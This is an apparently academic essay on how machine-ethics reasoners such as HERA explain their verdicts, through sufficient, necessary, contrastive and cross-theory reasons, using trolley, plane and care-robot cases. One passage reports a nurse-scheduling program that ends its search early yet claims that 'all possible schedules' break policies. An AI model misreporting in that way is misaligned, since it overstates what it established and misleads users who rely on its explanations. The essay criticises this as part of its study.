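Necessary reasons can also reveal a fact that is easy to miss in a sufficient reason. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) discusses a program that admits a student called Luna. She passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown, and has applied before. One of the four sufficient reasons for admitting her is that she passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown, which makes the decision look mostly merit-based.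 But her hometown is the only fact that is necessary by itself. Without it, the program would have rejected her whatever her grades.

The counterfactual about refraining has a different problem. It could never come true, because refraining never causes anything in HERA's models. HERA has a component that removes impossible combinations, such as a consequence that is both good and bad, but the rules that Lindner and Möllney list for it do not exclude cases where refraining causes something. If they did, φ would be true in every possible case, whatever the facts about the two people. The explanation would then be that do-no-harm, in models of this kind, always permits refraining, which is a more honest explanation than a remark about person 1. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) reports a similar benefit for classifiers. Taking background constraints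 into account makes the reasons more concise and reveals some that would otherwise be missed.

Still, the impossible counterfactual may help a user who thinks that standing by killed person 1. It shows that this user need not reject do-no-harm, because do-no-harm would forbid standing by if the model included it as a cause of the death.

### When one reason would have been enough

The method has trouble when an act is wrong for two reasons, each sufficient on its own. Möllney illustrates the logic with a forest fire. If the forest burns only when lightning strikes *and* someone drops a match, each event is necessary but not sufficient. If either is enough and both happen, each is sufficient but not necessary, which philosophers call overdetermination.

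Suppose that pulling the lever kills both person 1 and person 2. Do-no-harm forbids it, and each death provides a sufficient reason:

- Bad(d1) ∧ Causes(a1, d1)
- Bad(d2) ∧ Causes(a1, d2)

A necessary reason has to break both of these when it fails, so it takes one statement from each. That gives four:

- Bad(d1) ∨ Bad(d2)
- Bad(d1) ∨ Causes(a1, d2)
- Causes(a1, d1) ∨ Bad(d2)
- Causes(a1, d1) ∨ Causes(a1, d2)

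Every necessary reason mentions both deaths, while each sufficient reason mentions only one. No necessary reason is therefore part of a sufficient reason, so HERA cannot give a short explanation. Lindner and Möllney conclude that the component that writes the sentences must be able to fall back on necessary or sufficient reasons.

The choice between these reasons matters to the user. "Pulling is wrong because it causes person 1's death" correctly states half of a sufficient reason, but it suggests that pulling would be fine if person 1 were off the track. The last of the four necessary reasons is the useful one because it implies that the bystander may pull the lever only if pulling causes neither death. The other three have counterfactuals in which somebody's death is no longer bad, which no bystander can bring about.

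Whether the problem arises depends partly on how the modeller represents the deaths. If a single variable stands for "both people die", there is just one bad consequence and the short explanation works again. The ordinary trolley model already treats the five deaths as a single consequence. But such a model cannot represent a partial rescue. If someone saves one of the two people, "both people die" becomes false, and the model no longer includes any harm.

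The same thing happens with plans that contain several acts. In their 2020 paper, Krarup and colleagues describe a plan for which Bad(lying) is both a sufficient and a necessary reason why the plan is impermissible. Take away the lie, and the objection goes with it. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, add the harder case of a plan with three actions, of which the first is good and the other two are bad. The act-deontological principle permits a plan only if none of its actions is bad:

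¬Bad(a1) ∧ ¬Bad(a2) ∧ ¬Bad(a3).

Suppose that a robot plans to greet a guard (a1), lie to him (a2) and steal his keys (a3). Bad(a2) and Bad(a3) are each a sufficient reason for forbidding the plan. To get the necessary reason, the program computes a minimal hitting set, which contains at least one statement from every sufficient reason and nothing superfluous. Here it is {Bad(a2), Bad(a3)}. If the program cited only the lie, the user might ask for the same theft without the lie. It is more useful to explain that both the lie and the theft make the plan wrong, and that the robot must avoid both.

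As a formula, the necessary reason is Bad(a2) *or* Bad(a3), since it is false only when both parts are false. A program that translated this literally would produce the explanation that the plan is wrong because lying or stealing is bad, which suggests doubt about which one is bad. Krarup and colleagues rightly use "and" in their English sentence, because both statements are true.

The advice to avoid both also applies to the footbridge, where pushing the big man fails two conditions of double effect. If an explanation cited only the badness of pushing, a user could suggest dropping the man through a trapdoor instead. That might avoid that objection, but it would still use his death to save the five.

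### The cost of finding and reading the reasons

HERA finds the reasons for the do-no-harm verdict on refraining very quickly, but Lindner and Möllney report that it needs several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer for the same trolley case under double effect. HERA looks for every prime implicant, and finding even one is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast on every large problem of this type. According to *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023), the number of sufficient reasons for a single decision can also grow exponentially with the number of variables, even if the classifier is a simple decision tree.

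Möllney timed her version on a case involving a hijacked plane. Terrorists intend to fly a plane with 100 passengers into a building with 500 people inside. The government can shoot it down over a desert or refrain, and the passengers die either way. The model has only three consequences: the passengers' deaths, the building's destruction and the deaths of the people in it. Rewriting the double-effect formula as a list of alternatives, from which her program reads off the reasons, still took 4 minutes and 39 seconds. For cases where the user does not need an explanation immediately, she suggests computing explanations in advance and storing them. That would not help a passenger in a self-driving car who had to approve a decision within seconds.

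The program does not rank the reasons it gives, so someone has to pick out the relevant ones. For example, double effect permits shooting the plane down, and the program gave two sufficient and twelve necessary reasons for this verdict. One of the twelve is that the passengers' deaths are not the means of preserving the building. Another, obviously more relevant, is that their deaths are not the means of saving the 500 people. A robot that picked a reason at random might give the one about the building.

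The reasons for the opposite act were odder still. Möllney's program classifies refraining as forbidden instead of "not applicable", and one of its nine sufficient reasons is that the government intends none of the three consequences. As Möllney notes, a user could reasonably ask why that makes refraining wrong. The explanation accurately reflects the formula and exposes a weakness in it that the verdict "forbidden" alone would have hidden.

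Her partial remedy is to group statements that belong together. The ordinary method splits "causes a death, and the death is bad" into two statements and may report only one of them. Treating the phrase as one unit until the calculation is finished keeps the two parts together. Refraining was forbidden for nine sufficient reasons, and grouping reduced these to two: the government intends nothing good by refraining, and the consequences do not add up to more than zero.

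The effect was greatest for the Pareto principle, which permits shooting because no other option dominates it. The program originally found four sufficient reasons with two parts each. A necessary reason takes one part from each of them, so there were 16 necessary reasons (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). Grouping each pair into a unit left only one, which amounts to saying that shooting avoids at least one bad thing, or secures at least one good thing, where refraining does not. For the lever that kills two people, grouping would leave one necessary reason instead of four, namely that pulling causes at least one bad death. It would not bring back the short explanation, because that reason still covers both deaths.

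Grouping requires the programmer to mark the units for each new principle, and the output for double effect still contained twelve necessary reasons, not counting trivial ones stating that a consequence does not cause itself. Möllney judged the clarity of the explanations by reading them herself and did not test them on users. Lindner and Möllney say only that a user study was under way.

Faster methods exist for some formulas. Lindner and Möllney planned to use the simple form of do-no-harm, whose brackets contain only two statements each. Darwiche and Ji go further by first computing what they call the complete reason, a formula that contains all the sufficient and necessary reasons for a decision. If no "or" in the original formula joins parts that share a variable, computing it takes a single pass, in which the program removes whatever is false in the case and simplifies the rest.

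The do-no-harm formula for refraining meets this condition. Its only false statement is ¬Bad(d1), and striking it out leaves

¬Causes(a2, d1) ∧ (¬Bad(¬d2) ∨ ¬Causes(a2, ¬d2)).

The two parts of this formula are HERA's two necessary reasons, and taking one statement from each part gives its two sufficient reasons. This avoids listing the false implicants and then discarding them.

Darwiche and Ji also have an algorithm that, for a broad class of complete reasons, lists the shortest necessary reasons in time polynomial in the length of the output. The shortest sufficient reasons remain hard to find, although their algorithm for these did well in tests. This favors necessary reasons for a robot that has to answer quickly. But Darwiche and Ji worked on classifiers such as decision trees, not ethical principles, so we don't know how much time their methods would save on double effect. A faster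 program also wouldn't make it easier for the user to take in twelve reasons at once.

### Listeners who do not know the principle

Lindner and Möllney acknowledge that a correct reason can still mean nothing to the person who hears it. If the reason given is that pulling the lever is wrong because it causes person 2's death, a listener who has never heard of the do-no-harm principle may ask why that settles the matter, given that person 1 dies otherwise. They leave open whether the answer should be a fuller explanation or a dialogue.

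For do-no-harm, one extra sentence would probably be enough: "This principle forbids any act that causes something bad. Pulling the lever would cause person 2's death." A verdict table already has a place for the first sentence, next to the principle's name. The name alone doesn't help much, since few users will know what "double effect" means.

Double effect is harder to explain because it has five conditions. Möllney observes that one failed condition is a sufficient reason to forbid an act, while an act is permitted only if all five hold. A verdict of "forbidden" can therefore be explained briefly and completely, but an explanation of "permitted" must either list every condition or give a single necessary one and leave out most of the principle. A reasonable compromise would be to cite the condition that people are most likely to doubt. In the ordinary trolley case, that would be the fourth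 condition, that the death of the one person is not the means of saving the five. Krarup and colleagues suspect that users will need an explanation of the principle itself when it consists of several rules.

The user may not know the model either. "Pulling is wrong because person 2's death is bad" makes sense only to someone who knows that pulling causes this death. Grouping solves this part of the problem by keeping the two facts together. Most of the ungrouped reasons fail Möllney's standard that users should not have to study the principles and models before asking for an explanation.

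### The hospital visitor

Lindner and Möllney take their other objection from the philosopher Michael Stocker, who in 1976 described someone visiting a friend in the hospital. If the friend asks why the visitor came, the friend hopes to hear that the visitor cares. "Because visiting is not bad" and "because visiting you does no harm" would be strange answers, but both would be correct outputs of HERA, under the deontological and do-no-harm principles respectively.

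One could reply that HERA's reasons explain why a principle permits an act, not why someone performed it, and many permissible acts are not worth doing. This is a good defense of a program that only advises. If a nurse asks whether a visit would break any rule, "it does no harm" is a good answer.

The defense is weaker for a robot that acts on its principles and then explains itself to the people affected. When a patient asks a care robot why it has come to her room, she is asking for its motive. Citing a different principle would not help, because "your visit had the highest total utility" is no warmer. Having the robot say it cares would misreport how it reached its decision, because HERA's formulas contain causes, intentions and utilities but nothing that corresponds to concern for this particular patient.

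A more promising response is to change the basis for the robot's decisions. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning agents that make moral decisions based on normative reasons, which are considerations that count for or against an act. If such a robot had visited because the patient was alone and had asked for company, it could truthfully say so. This would not show that the robot cares about her, but its answer would at least be about her rather than about a principle.

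## Answering "why this rather than that?"

A robot that follows the do-no-harm principle will not pull the lever to save the five people. If a bystander asks why, HERA's short explanation is that refraining does not cause the five people's deaths. That is correct, but the bystander probably wanted to know why the robot did not pull the lever, and the explanation does not mention pulling it.

A contrastive explanation answers "why A rather than B?" by citing the difference between A and B. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 social science publications, from which Miller concludes that people want this kind of explanation. Even someone who asks only "Why A?" usually has a B in mind, and listeners are good at guessing it from the wording and tone. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling A the fact and B the foil.

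An explanation can fail if the explainer guesses wrong about which alternative the asker has in mind. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. Moral explanations can fail in the same way. The act-deontological principle permits pulling the lever because pulling is not bad in itself, but this cannot explain why anyone should pull rather than refrain, since refraining is not bad in itself either.

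Some people dispute that every why-question has a hidden alternative. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think people often ask plain questions out of curiosity and save contrastive ones for events that surprise them. On that view, a student browsing a verdict table may want only the reason for one verdict, while a bystander who has watched a robot let five people die is more likely to want a comparison.

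Some evidence that people ask contrastive questions comes from a study of plans rather than moral verdicts. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people computer-generated plans in three scenarios and collected 168 questions. They classified 151 of these (89.9%) as contrastive questions about a particular decision. However, the largest group, 75 questions, was about why an act was in the plan "rather than not being used", and almost any plain "Why A?" fits that description. People compared one act with another in only 35 questions. The 89.9% figure therefore depends partly on how the researchers interpreted the questions.

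This matters because, on Lipton's analysis, explaining why A happened rather than not-A requires giving all the causes of A, so the contrast doesn't shorten the explanation. A designer should therefore try to get the user to name the alternative when three or more acts are available. With only two, the negation already identifies the alternative, since "not refraining" just means pulling.

### Changing the act or changing the facts

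Contrastive questions are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones. "Why refrain rather than pull?" is contrastive because it compares two acts under the same facts. The counterfactual question "What would have to be different for do-no-harm to permit pulling?" is about one act under changed facts, such as an empty sidetrack.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) similarly distinguishes contrastive questions, which are about something the agent did, from counterfactual questions, which are about something hypothetical. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) describes counterfactual explanations as identifying the past events that would have brought about the foil. A bystander cannot change who is on the sidetrack, so the contrast between acts is more useful for deciding what to do. The counterfactual is better for learning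 where the boundary lies between what the principle permits and what it forbids.

### From a question to a second plan

In their 2020 workshop paper, Krarup and colleagues applied contrastive explanation to a care robot whose goal is to get an elderly man called Frank to exercise. It can lie to him or beg him. A moderator asks why the robot lies rather than begs, and a planner (a program that searches for a series of acts that reaches a goal) produces a plan that includes begging. The system then tests both plans under the deontological principle. Its explanation is that the original plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, whereas the alternative is permissible because begging him is not bad. This works well because both halves address whether the act is bad in itself.

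The 2020 system applied the principle only to finished plans. The planner looked for any plan in which the robot begged, so in a bigger problem it might return one in which the robot begged Frank and lied to his doctor. The user would then learn that the alternative was impermissible, even if an honest version existed. In 2022, Krarup and colleagues dealt with this by making the planner look for an alternative that satisfies the principle. The new system has six steps, which they illustrate with a railway conductor whose planning system has decided to refrain:

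1. The user names an alternative and a principle. The conductor asks why the system refrained rather than pulling the lever, and chooses do-no-harm.
2. The system turns the question into a constraint, "pull the lever", and adds it to the planning problem together with the principle.
3. The planner solves the new problem. If no plan satisfies both the constraint and the principle, the system drops the principle and tries again, so that it has an alternative to discuss.
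4. The system computes the necessary reason for the verdict on each of the two plans.
5. It takes the difference between the two reasons and puts it into words.
6. The user accepts the answer or asks again, perhaps with another alternative or another principle.

Dropping the principle in step 3 gives the system an actual plan to examine, so it can identify what is wrong with that plan. Otherwise, the conductor would learn only that no permissible plan includes pulling.

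The system accepts only questions about which acts a plan includes and in what order. The conductor can ask about pulling, but not about an empty sidetrack or about why causing one death should matter more than allowing five. The user and the planner also need a shared vocabulary. If the conductor suggests sounding the whistle and the model contains no such act, the system cannot turn the suggestion into a constraint.

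### Building each principle into the planning problem

A planning problem is a tuple Π = ⟨V, A, s₀, s⋆⟩, where V is a set of statements that can be true or false, A is the set of acts, s₀ is the starting state and s⋆ is the goal. For the trolley:

- V = {5willdie, 1willdie, done}
- A = {pull, refrain}
- s₀: 5willdie is true, and 1willdie and done are false
- s⋆: done is true
- pull makes 5willdie false, 1willdie true and done true
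- refrain makes done true and changes nothing else.

The utilities are the same as in HERA's model of the trolley, and "done" has a utility of zero.

The definition of causing differs from HERA's in having no but-for test. A plan causes a fact if the fact is true at the end and was an effect of some act in the plan. Refraining still does not cause the five deaths, since its only effect is "done". But in the overloaded boat case, if the modeller lists the man's death as an effect of throwing him overboard, the throw causes it under this definition, and do-no-harm forbids the throw. HERA's version permits it because he would have drowned anyway. A designer who combined results from both programs could get two contradictory rows labelled "do no harm".

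Krarup and colleagues write Π × e for the problem Π restricted to plans that satisfy the principle e. They build this restricted problem differently for each principle.

Under the **act-deontological principle**, the system deletes all acts with a negative utility, so the planner cannot use them. In the trolley case, it deletes nothing. In a footbridge model that gives pushing a utility of −1, it would delete the push.

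For the **utilitarian principle**, the system goes through the possible combinations of facts from highest total utility to lowest, using the planner to look for a plan that reaches each one, and stops when it finds one. In the trolley case, the best combination has everyone alive, for a total of +6, but no plan reaches it. The next best has the one dead and the five alive, for +4, and pulling the lever reaches it. If the best reachable combination doesn't include the original goal, the system reports that the goal is impermissible. This search can be slow, since n statements have 2ⁿ combinations. The trolley model has only eight combinations, but a model with 20 statements would have more than a million.

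**Do-no-harm principle.** For each bad fact p, the system adds a marker, produced_p, which starts as false. Any act that makes p true also turns the marker on, and any act that makes p false turns it off. The system then adds a condition to the goal for every bad p:

¬p ∨ ¬produced_p.

A plan meets the condition if the bad thing is false at the end or the plan did not produce it. Pulling makes both 1willdie and produced_1willdie true, so it fails. Refraining leaves 5willdie true but does not make produced_5willdie true, so it passes.

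An act can turn a marker off again, so a robot may do harm as long as it undoes the harm before the plan ends. A modeller also has to be careful with names, because the published construction adds markers only for statements in V, not for their negations. It would track a death written as "dead" but miss one written as "not alive".

Krarup and colleagues state three results about these constructions:

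- Every plan for the restricted problem is also a plan for the original problem.
- Every plan for the restricted problem satisfies the principle.
- If the restricted problem has no plan, the original problem has no permissible plan.

The first two are soundness results, which guarantee that the system will not offer an alternative that is impossible or that breaks the chosen principle. The third, which they call weak completeness, means that if a search fails, no permissible plan exists, at least if the planner has searched everything.

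It is "weak" because the restricted problem needs to keep only one permissible plan, not all of them. Suppose there is one person on each track, so pulling and refraining have equal totals. The utilitarian search stops at one of the two outcomes, and the other act drops out of the restricted problem even though the principle permits it.

The order of the steps can also distort a utilitarian verdict. If the system first forces the robot to refrain and then looks for the best reachable outcome, it will judge refraining best because no other option is left. The system gets both cases right only if step 4 compares each plan with every outcome that was reachable in the *original* problem.

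The 2022 system covers fewer principles than the 2020 version, which was able to explain every principle in Lindner and colleagues' earlier paper on action plans, including double effect. Testing a finished plan against a principle is easier than building the principle into the search.

### The trolley dialogue under do-no-harm

The conductor's system has chosen to refrain, and the conductor asks why it did not pull the lever. No plan that includes pulling satisfies do-no-harm, so the system drops the principle and the planner returns the plan of pulling. The reasons for the two verdicts are:

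- refrain: permissible, because ¬Caused(5willdie)
- pull: impermissible, because Caused(1willdie).

In English, the system's answer is that refraining from pulling the lever is permissible because it does not cause the deaths of the five, while pulling it is impermissible because it causes the death of the one.

Unlike HERA's short explanation, this answer mentions the alternative, but it draws little contrast. Step 5 is supposed to extract the difference between the two reasons, but they have nothing in common, so the difference is both reasons in full. Miller criticizes this approach because two complete explanations do not take advantage of a contrastive question. The user still has to work out the difference.

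Logicians have begun to work on this problem. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines several versions of the question "Why P but not Q?", in which a program computes causes for both P and Q and compares them explicitly. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) notes that the separate explanations of P and Q may share no features, in which case there is no single best contrast. It formalizes ways for the explanations to share some features.

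In the trolley case, one can find the shared feature by hand. Someone dies whichever option the man chooses, and under do-no-harm the only difference that counts is whether he causes a death. A better answer would be "Someone will die either way, but he causes a death only if he pulls the lever." This is shorter, and a conductor who disagrees can see exactly what to object to, which is that the principle ignores the difference between one death and five.

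### A different principle for each act

The conductor is still not satisfied, so he asks the question again and this time chooses the utilitarian principle. The system answers that refraining is permissible under do-no-harm, because it does not cause the five deaths, and that pulling is permissible under utilitarianism, because saving five lives is better than saving one. The conductor agrees with the utilitarian outcome and decides to pull the lever.

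Both statements are true, but together they are misleading. The answer judges each act by a different principle, so it does not compare them by a single standard. Someone who read only this answer could easily conclude that both acts are fine, when each principle forbids the act that the other permits. The conductor learned in the first round that do-no-harm forbids pulling, but he does not learn in either round that the utilitarian principle forbids refraining.

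A user could also exploit this format, even without meaning to. The act-deontological principle permits both acts, so each act has two of the system's three principles in its favor. Krarup and colleagues suggest that users keep asking until they find a plan that meets their moral standards, but a conductor who does this can find a principle that permits whatever he already wanted to do.

The remedy is to apply both principles to both acts:

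| Principle | Refrain | Pull the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Do-no-harm | permitted: refraining does not cause the five deaths | forbidden: pulling causes the death of the one |
| Utilitarian | forbidden: one saved life is worse than five | permitted: five saved lives are better than one |

In prose, the second answer could then read:

> The system chose to refrain because it follows the do-no-harm principle. Pulling the lever would cause a death and refraining would not, so this principle permits refraining and forbids pulling. The utilitarian principle permits pulling and forbids refraining, because pulling saves five people and refraining saves one.

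This needs no new theory. Krarup and colleagues give all four verdicts when they discuss the trolley problem, and for their user study they wrote a sentence for the missing one, about refraining under utilitarianism.

The opening sentence of the rewritten answer matters because the conductor asked why the system refrained, and the utilitarian principle played no part in that decision. Miller distinguishes explaining how a decision came about from justifying it by showing why it is good. The system's second answer justifies pulling on utilitarian grounds, although the question was why it refrained.

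To produce such answers automatically, a program should find the alternative plan once and then judge both plans by every principle. If it searched for a new alternative under each principle, the rows might describe different plans. With Frank, for example, the deontological search would avoid any plan that includes a lie, but the utilitarian search might return one in which the robot both begs him and lies to him. The column heading would be "beg Frank" in either case, so the user couldn't tell that the verdicts were about different plans.

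This gives the user somewhat more to read. Two principles applied to two acts give four verdicts, and a third principle adds two more. In the trolley case, one short sentence would cover the extra row: "the deontological principle permits both."

### Contrastive answers for rule-bound agents

Planning around the user's alternative is still a standard method. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes turning the user's suggestion into a set of constraints, then comparing the resulting plan with the original as the explanation.

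In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) answer this kind of question for a program that schedules hospital nurses under twenty policies. The program may break policies, but each violation adds a penalty, and it looks for the schedule with the lowest total. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds three points, for instance, and understaffing a shift adds more than five. When a user asks why a nurse called Zelda has February 3 off, a second program forbids that day off, runs the scheduler again, and reports the policy that the new schedule breaks. In this case, the new schedule ignores Zelda's request that her weekly days off start on a Saturday.

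The method is less reliable when the search is hard. Another user asks why a nurse called Howard is not on the day shift on February 8. The scheduler cannot finish the search, so the program stops it after five seconds and uses the latest schedule it has found, in which another nurse, Yanni, loses her preferred shift. The program nevertheless outputs the explanation that "all possible schedules" with Howard on that shift would violate policies, which it has not established. A note below adds only that other schedules might violate *different* policies. An ethical planner can also run out of time. It should then report only that it found no permissible plan with the lever pulled, since one may still exist.

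Merhout and Inclezan showed the two explanations to 12 people. Nine found each one clear on first reading, but five wanted more information about Howard's case, and one asked for all the reasons instead of the note. The explanations concerned a work schedule and involved no conflict between ethical theories.

The penalties also make this design a poor model for a multi-theory reasoner. If each ethical principle were a policy with a penalty, the program would settle the conflict by adding up the penalties. The user would see which principles the rejected act breaks, but might not learn that the chosen act breaks one as well.

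Another kind of answer names the rule that blocks the alternative. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026) reviews explanations for answer-set programming, the rule-based language that Merhout and Inclezan use. Its example is a 25-year-old donkey whose owner sells it rather than making it a musician. The explanation gives the rules that lead to the sale, the rule that would otherwise make the donkey a musician, and the rule that blocks this because musicians may not be older than 21. In the trolley case, the blocking rule would be do-no-harm's ban on causing a death. The user then also knows which rule to reject to get the other act.

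Winikoff uses the contrast to filter the reasons the program already has. In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get free coffee from the kitchen. When asked why it fetched the card, it gives six reasons, including that a colleague with a better coffee machine is out of her office. When asked why it fetched its own card *rather than a colleague's*, it gives two: it has a card, and it prefers to use its own. The other four apply equally to both cards. If the user names no alternative, the program keeps every reason that would be relevant to at least one plausible alternative.

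In tests on 1,000 randomly generated agents, Winikoff found that contrastive explanations stayed about the same length even as full explanations grew beyond ten reasons. A similar filter might shorten the list of twelve necessary reasons that Möllney's program gave for shooting down the hijacked plane. In an answer to "why shoot rather than refrain?", it would drop the reason that the passengers' deaths are not the means of preserving the building, because that is also true if the government refrains.

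Winikoff also compared contrastive explanations, full explanations and no explanation, and analyzed responses from 104 people. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, not about moral verdicts. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with median ratings on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But they did not produce significantly more trust than no explanation. When participants chose between contrastive and full explanations, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

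One scenario may explain why people sometimes preferred the full explanation. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it in the air. Winikoff suspects that participants did not have that alternative in mind. They may have wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, and the filter had removed the relevant reason, which was that the pancake was ready. He recommends letting users state the alternative themselves. A multi-theory reasoner with a fixed list of acts could simply have the user select two columns of the verdict table.

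## Explaining why two theories disagree about the same act

A user can compare two acts by selecting two columns of a verdict table. They can also select two rows in one column, such as the utilitarian and do-no-harm verdicts on throwing the switch, and ask for a cross-theory explanation of why one principle permits the act and the other forbids it.

Two theories can give opposite verdicts on an act because the case was described differently, because the acts and outcomes were given different values, or because the theories' rules count different facts. Only a difference in the rules is a disagreement between theories. Saying only that the theories differ may therefore get the source of the conflict wrong, and even when correct, it doesn't help anyone decide between them. HERA applies every principle to the same causal agency model, so all the verdicts in one table share a description and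 a set of values. When users compare that table with their own opinion, or with a table somebody else built, the descriptions or values may differ.

### One principle, two models

The act-deontological principle forbids the bystander to pull the lever only if the modeller scores pulling itself as bad. Lindner and Möllney think this score is justified for a modeller who holds that pulling the lever and causing the death are really the same thing. The score then depends on how the modeller describes the act. Two modellers can agree that an act is permissible unless it is bad in itself and still reach different verdicts, because one thinks the bystander moves a lever and a death follows, while the other thinks the bystander kills someone. They need to settle what the bystander does, since arguing about deontology would not resolve their disagreement.

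The care robot's lie shows how values can affect verdicts. Double effect forbids the lie in both models from Lindner and colleagues, but the verdicts of two other principles differ between them. Those two rows are new calculations from HERA's definitions.

| Principle | −1 on the false belief | −1 on the act of lying |
|---|---|---|
| Double effect | forbidden (fourth condition: bad means) | forbidden (first condition: bad act) |
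| Act-deontological | permitted | forbidden |
| Do-no-harm | forbidden | permitted |

The act-deontological and do-no-harm principles disagree about the lie in both models, but the one that forbids it in one model permits it in the other. This is because the act-deontological principle depends on the utility of the act itself, while do-no-harm depends on the utilities of what the act causes. A user who saw only the left-hand column might conclude that do-no-harm is the stricter principle about lying, but that result depends on one modeller's choice. Counting the false belief as neutral also affects the Pareto principle. Lying then has no bad consequences, so it dominates refraining, and the principle forbids the robot to stay honest.

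To find the source of a disagreement, a designer can run both principles on the same model. If the verdicts still differ, the disagreement comes from the principles. If they agree, it came from the models, and the designer can swap in the other modeller's equations and then their utilities to see which caused it.

### A procedure for comparing the rules

Once both principles use the same model, a designer can build the explanation in four steps:

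1. Compute the reasons for each principle's verdict on the act.
2. Cross out the facts that both sets of reasons use.
3. State the fact that one principle uses and the other ignores.
4. Change that fact in the model and judge the act again by both principles.

HERA supplies the reasons for step 1. The idea of citing only a difference, used in steps 2 and 3, comes from work on contrastive explanation. Combining the steps for pairs of ethical theories is a proposal, not a published method, and no user study supports it.

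Take the switch. Do-no-harm forbids throwing it because Bad(c1) ∧ Causes(a1, c1): the death of the one person is bad and throwing causes it. The utilitarian principle permits throwing because +4 is more than −4, and those totals depend on what happens to all six people under both options. Both reasons use the badness of the one death, so step 2 removes it. That leaves causation on one side and the fate of the five on the other:

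Both principles count the death of the one person as bad. Do-no-harm forbids throwing the switch because that would cause the death, and it doesn't take the five lives saved into account. The utilitarian principle permits throwing it because saving five people outweighs one death, regardless of who or what causes the deaths.

Step 2 has to compare facts rather than formulas. Lindner and Möllney's logic for computing reasons can express that an outcome is good, bad or neutral, but it cannot compare utilities freely, so a program would need a separate template for the utilitarian half of the explanation.

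Step 4 checks whether step 3 picked out the right fact. The utilitarian principle permits the robot's lie and double effect forbids it. Both treat the false belief as bad and Mr. Smith's health as good, and double effect also adds the two together in its fifth condition. The remaining possible explanation is that the false belief is the *means* to his health. To test this, suppose the robot's plea motivates Mr. Smith whether or not he believes it, so that c2 := a1 replaces c2 := c1. The false belief becomes a side effect, and double effect permits the lie. The utilitarian total for lying stays at +4, so the two principles now agree, which shows that they disagreed because the false belief was a means.

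### Two formal accounts of contrast

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, offers a formal model that a cross-theory question fits quite well. It separates two kinds of contrast. In "Why P rather than Q?", the foil Q did not happen. In "Why P but Q?", both things happened, in different situations, and Q is a "surrogate". Miller writes this kind of question as

Why (M, u) ⊨ φ but (M′, u′) ⊨ ψ?

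Here M and M′ are models, which Miller interprets as algorithms, and u and u′ are their inputs. He mentions that M′ could be an updated version of M that gives a different answer to the same input. For a cross-theory question, M can be a program that applies do-no-harm and M′ one that applies the utilitarian principle, with the trolley case as the input to both. Both verdicts are actual outputs, so neither is a foil. Miller demonstrates the account on image classification and planning, and applying it to ethical theories is an extension.

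In this account, an explanation can cite differences in the rules as well as in the facts. In one of Miller's examples, an old program fails to identify a bee with only five legs, and a new version succeeds because it also uses a label attached to the image. The explanation cites the new rule and the label. In the trolley case the facts are identical, so the explanation might cite only the rules, which amounts to saying that the theories are different. Miller lets the two halves of an explanation cite different variables only if one of the models lacks a variable. For his definition to produce the explanation "throwing causes the death", a designer would have to leave causation out of the utilitarian model. The four-step procedure avoids this by identifying which facts each rule uses.

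Miller's account also covers cases where two different rules give the *same* output. A user could ask why the utilitarian principle and double effect both permit throwing the switch, and learn that the first relies on the totals while the second also requires that the death not be a means.

*Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) shows that Miller's definition inherits problems from Halpern and Pearl's older definition of explanation. Suppose that either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, and the listener starts with no information about any of these events. The older definition yields no explanation of the fire, although "lightning" would be a good one. McAreavey and Liu propose two repairs, but only for questions with a hypothetical foil. They leave aside the version of Miller's definition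 for two actual events, which is the one cross-theory explanation needs.

Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, keep what two explanations have in common, which is the opposite of step 2. They work in formal argumentation, where a program represents arguments and the attacks between them, then works out which arguments can be accepted together. Their example adapts a Dutch police system for spotting fraudulent webshops. Suppose the program accepts that the usual rule for opening an investigation does not apply, but not that the shop is fraudulent. Someone has retracted the complaint about the shop. The retraction supports the accepted argument and undermines the other, so it appears in both explanations and is therefore the answer.

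Keeping the overlap makes sense there because a single fact decides both questions. When two ethical theories disagree, the overlap shows the user what both accept. That is still worth a sentence, so the explanation of the switch begins by saying that the one death is bad.

Borg and Bex also point out that argumentation makes conflicts explicit, so a program can find a foil when the user has not named one. A verdict table has the same advantage. If someone asks only why double effect forbids the lie, the program can search the column for a principle that permits it.

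### The boat with one equation changed

Changing a fact is more informative when several principles judge the new case. Suppose the big man in the boat case would survive the sinking, perhaps because he has the only life jacket, which the crew would take off him before throwing him in. The equation for his death then changes from c2 := a1 ∨ c1 to c2 := a1. The rest of the model stays the same.

Lindner and colleagues did not publish this variant. The altered columns and the whole do-no-harm row are a new calculation from HERA's definitions.

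| Principle | Throw: original | Throw: altered | Refrain: original | Refrain: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Double effect | permitted | permitted | not applicable | not applicable |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted | forbidden | **permitted** |
| Do-no-harm | permitted | **forbidden** | permitted | permitted |

The altered cells work out as follows:

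- **Utilitarian.** Throwing the man still totals +2. Refraining now spares him, so its total rises from −4 to +1 − 3 = −2. Throwing remains the better option.
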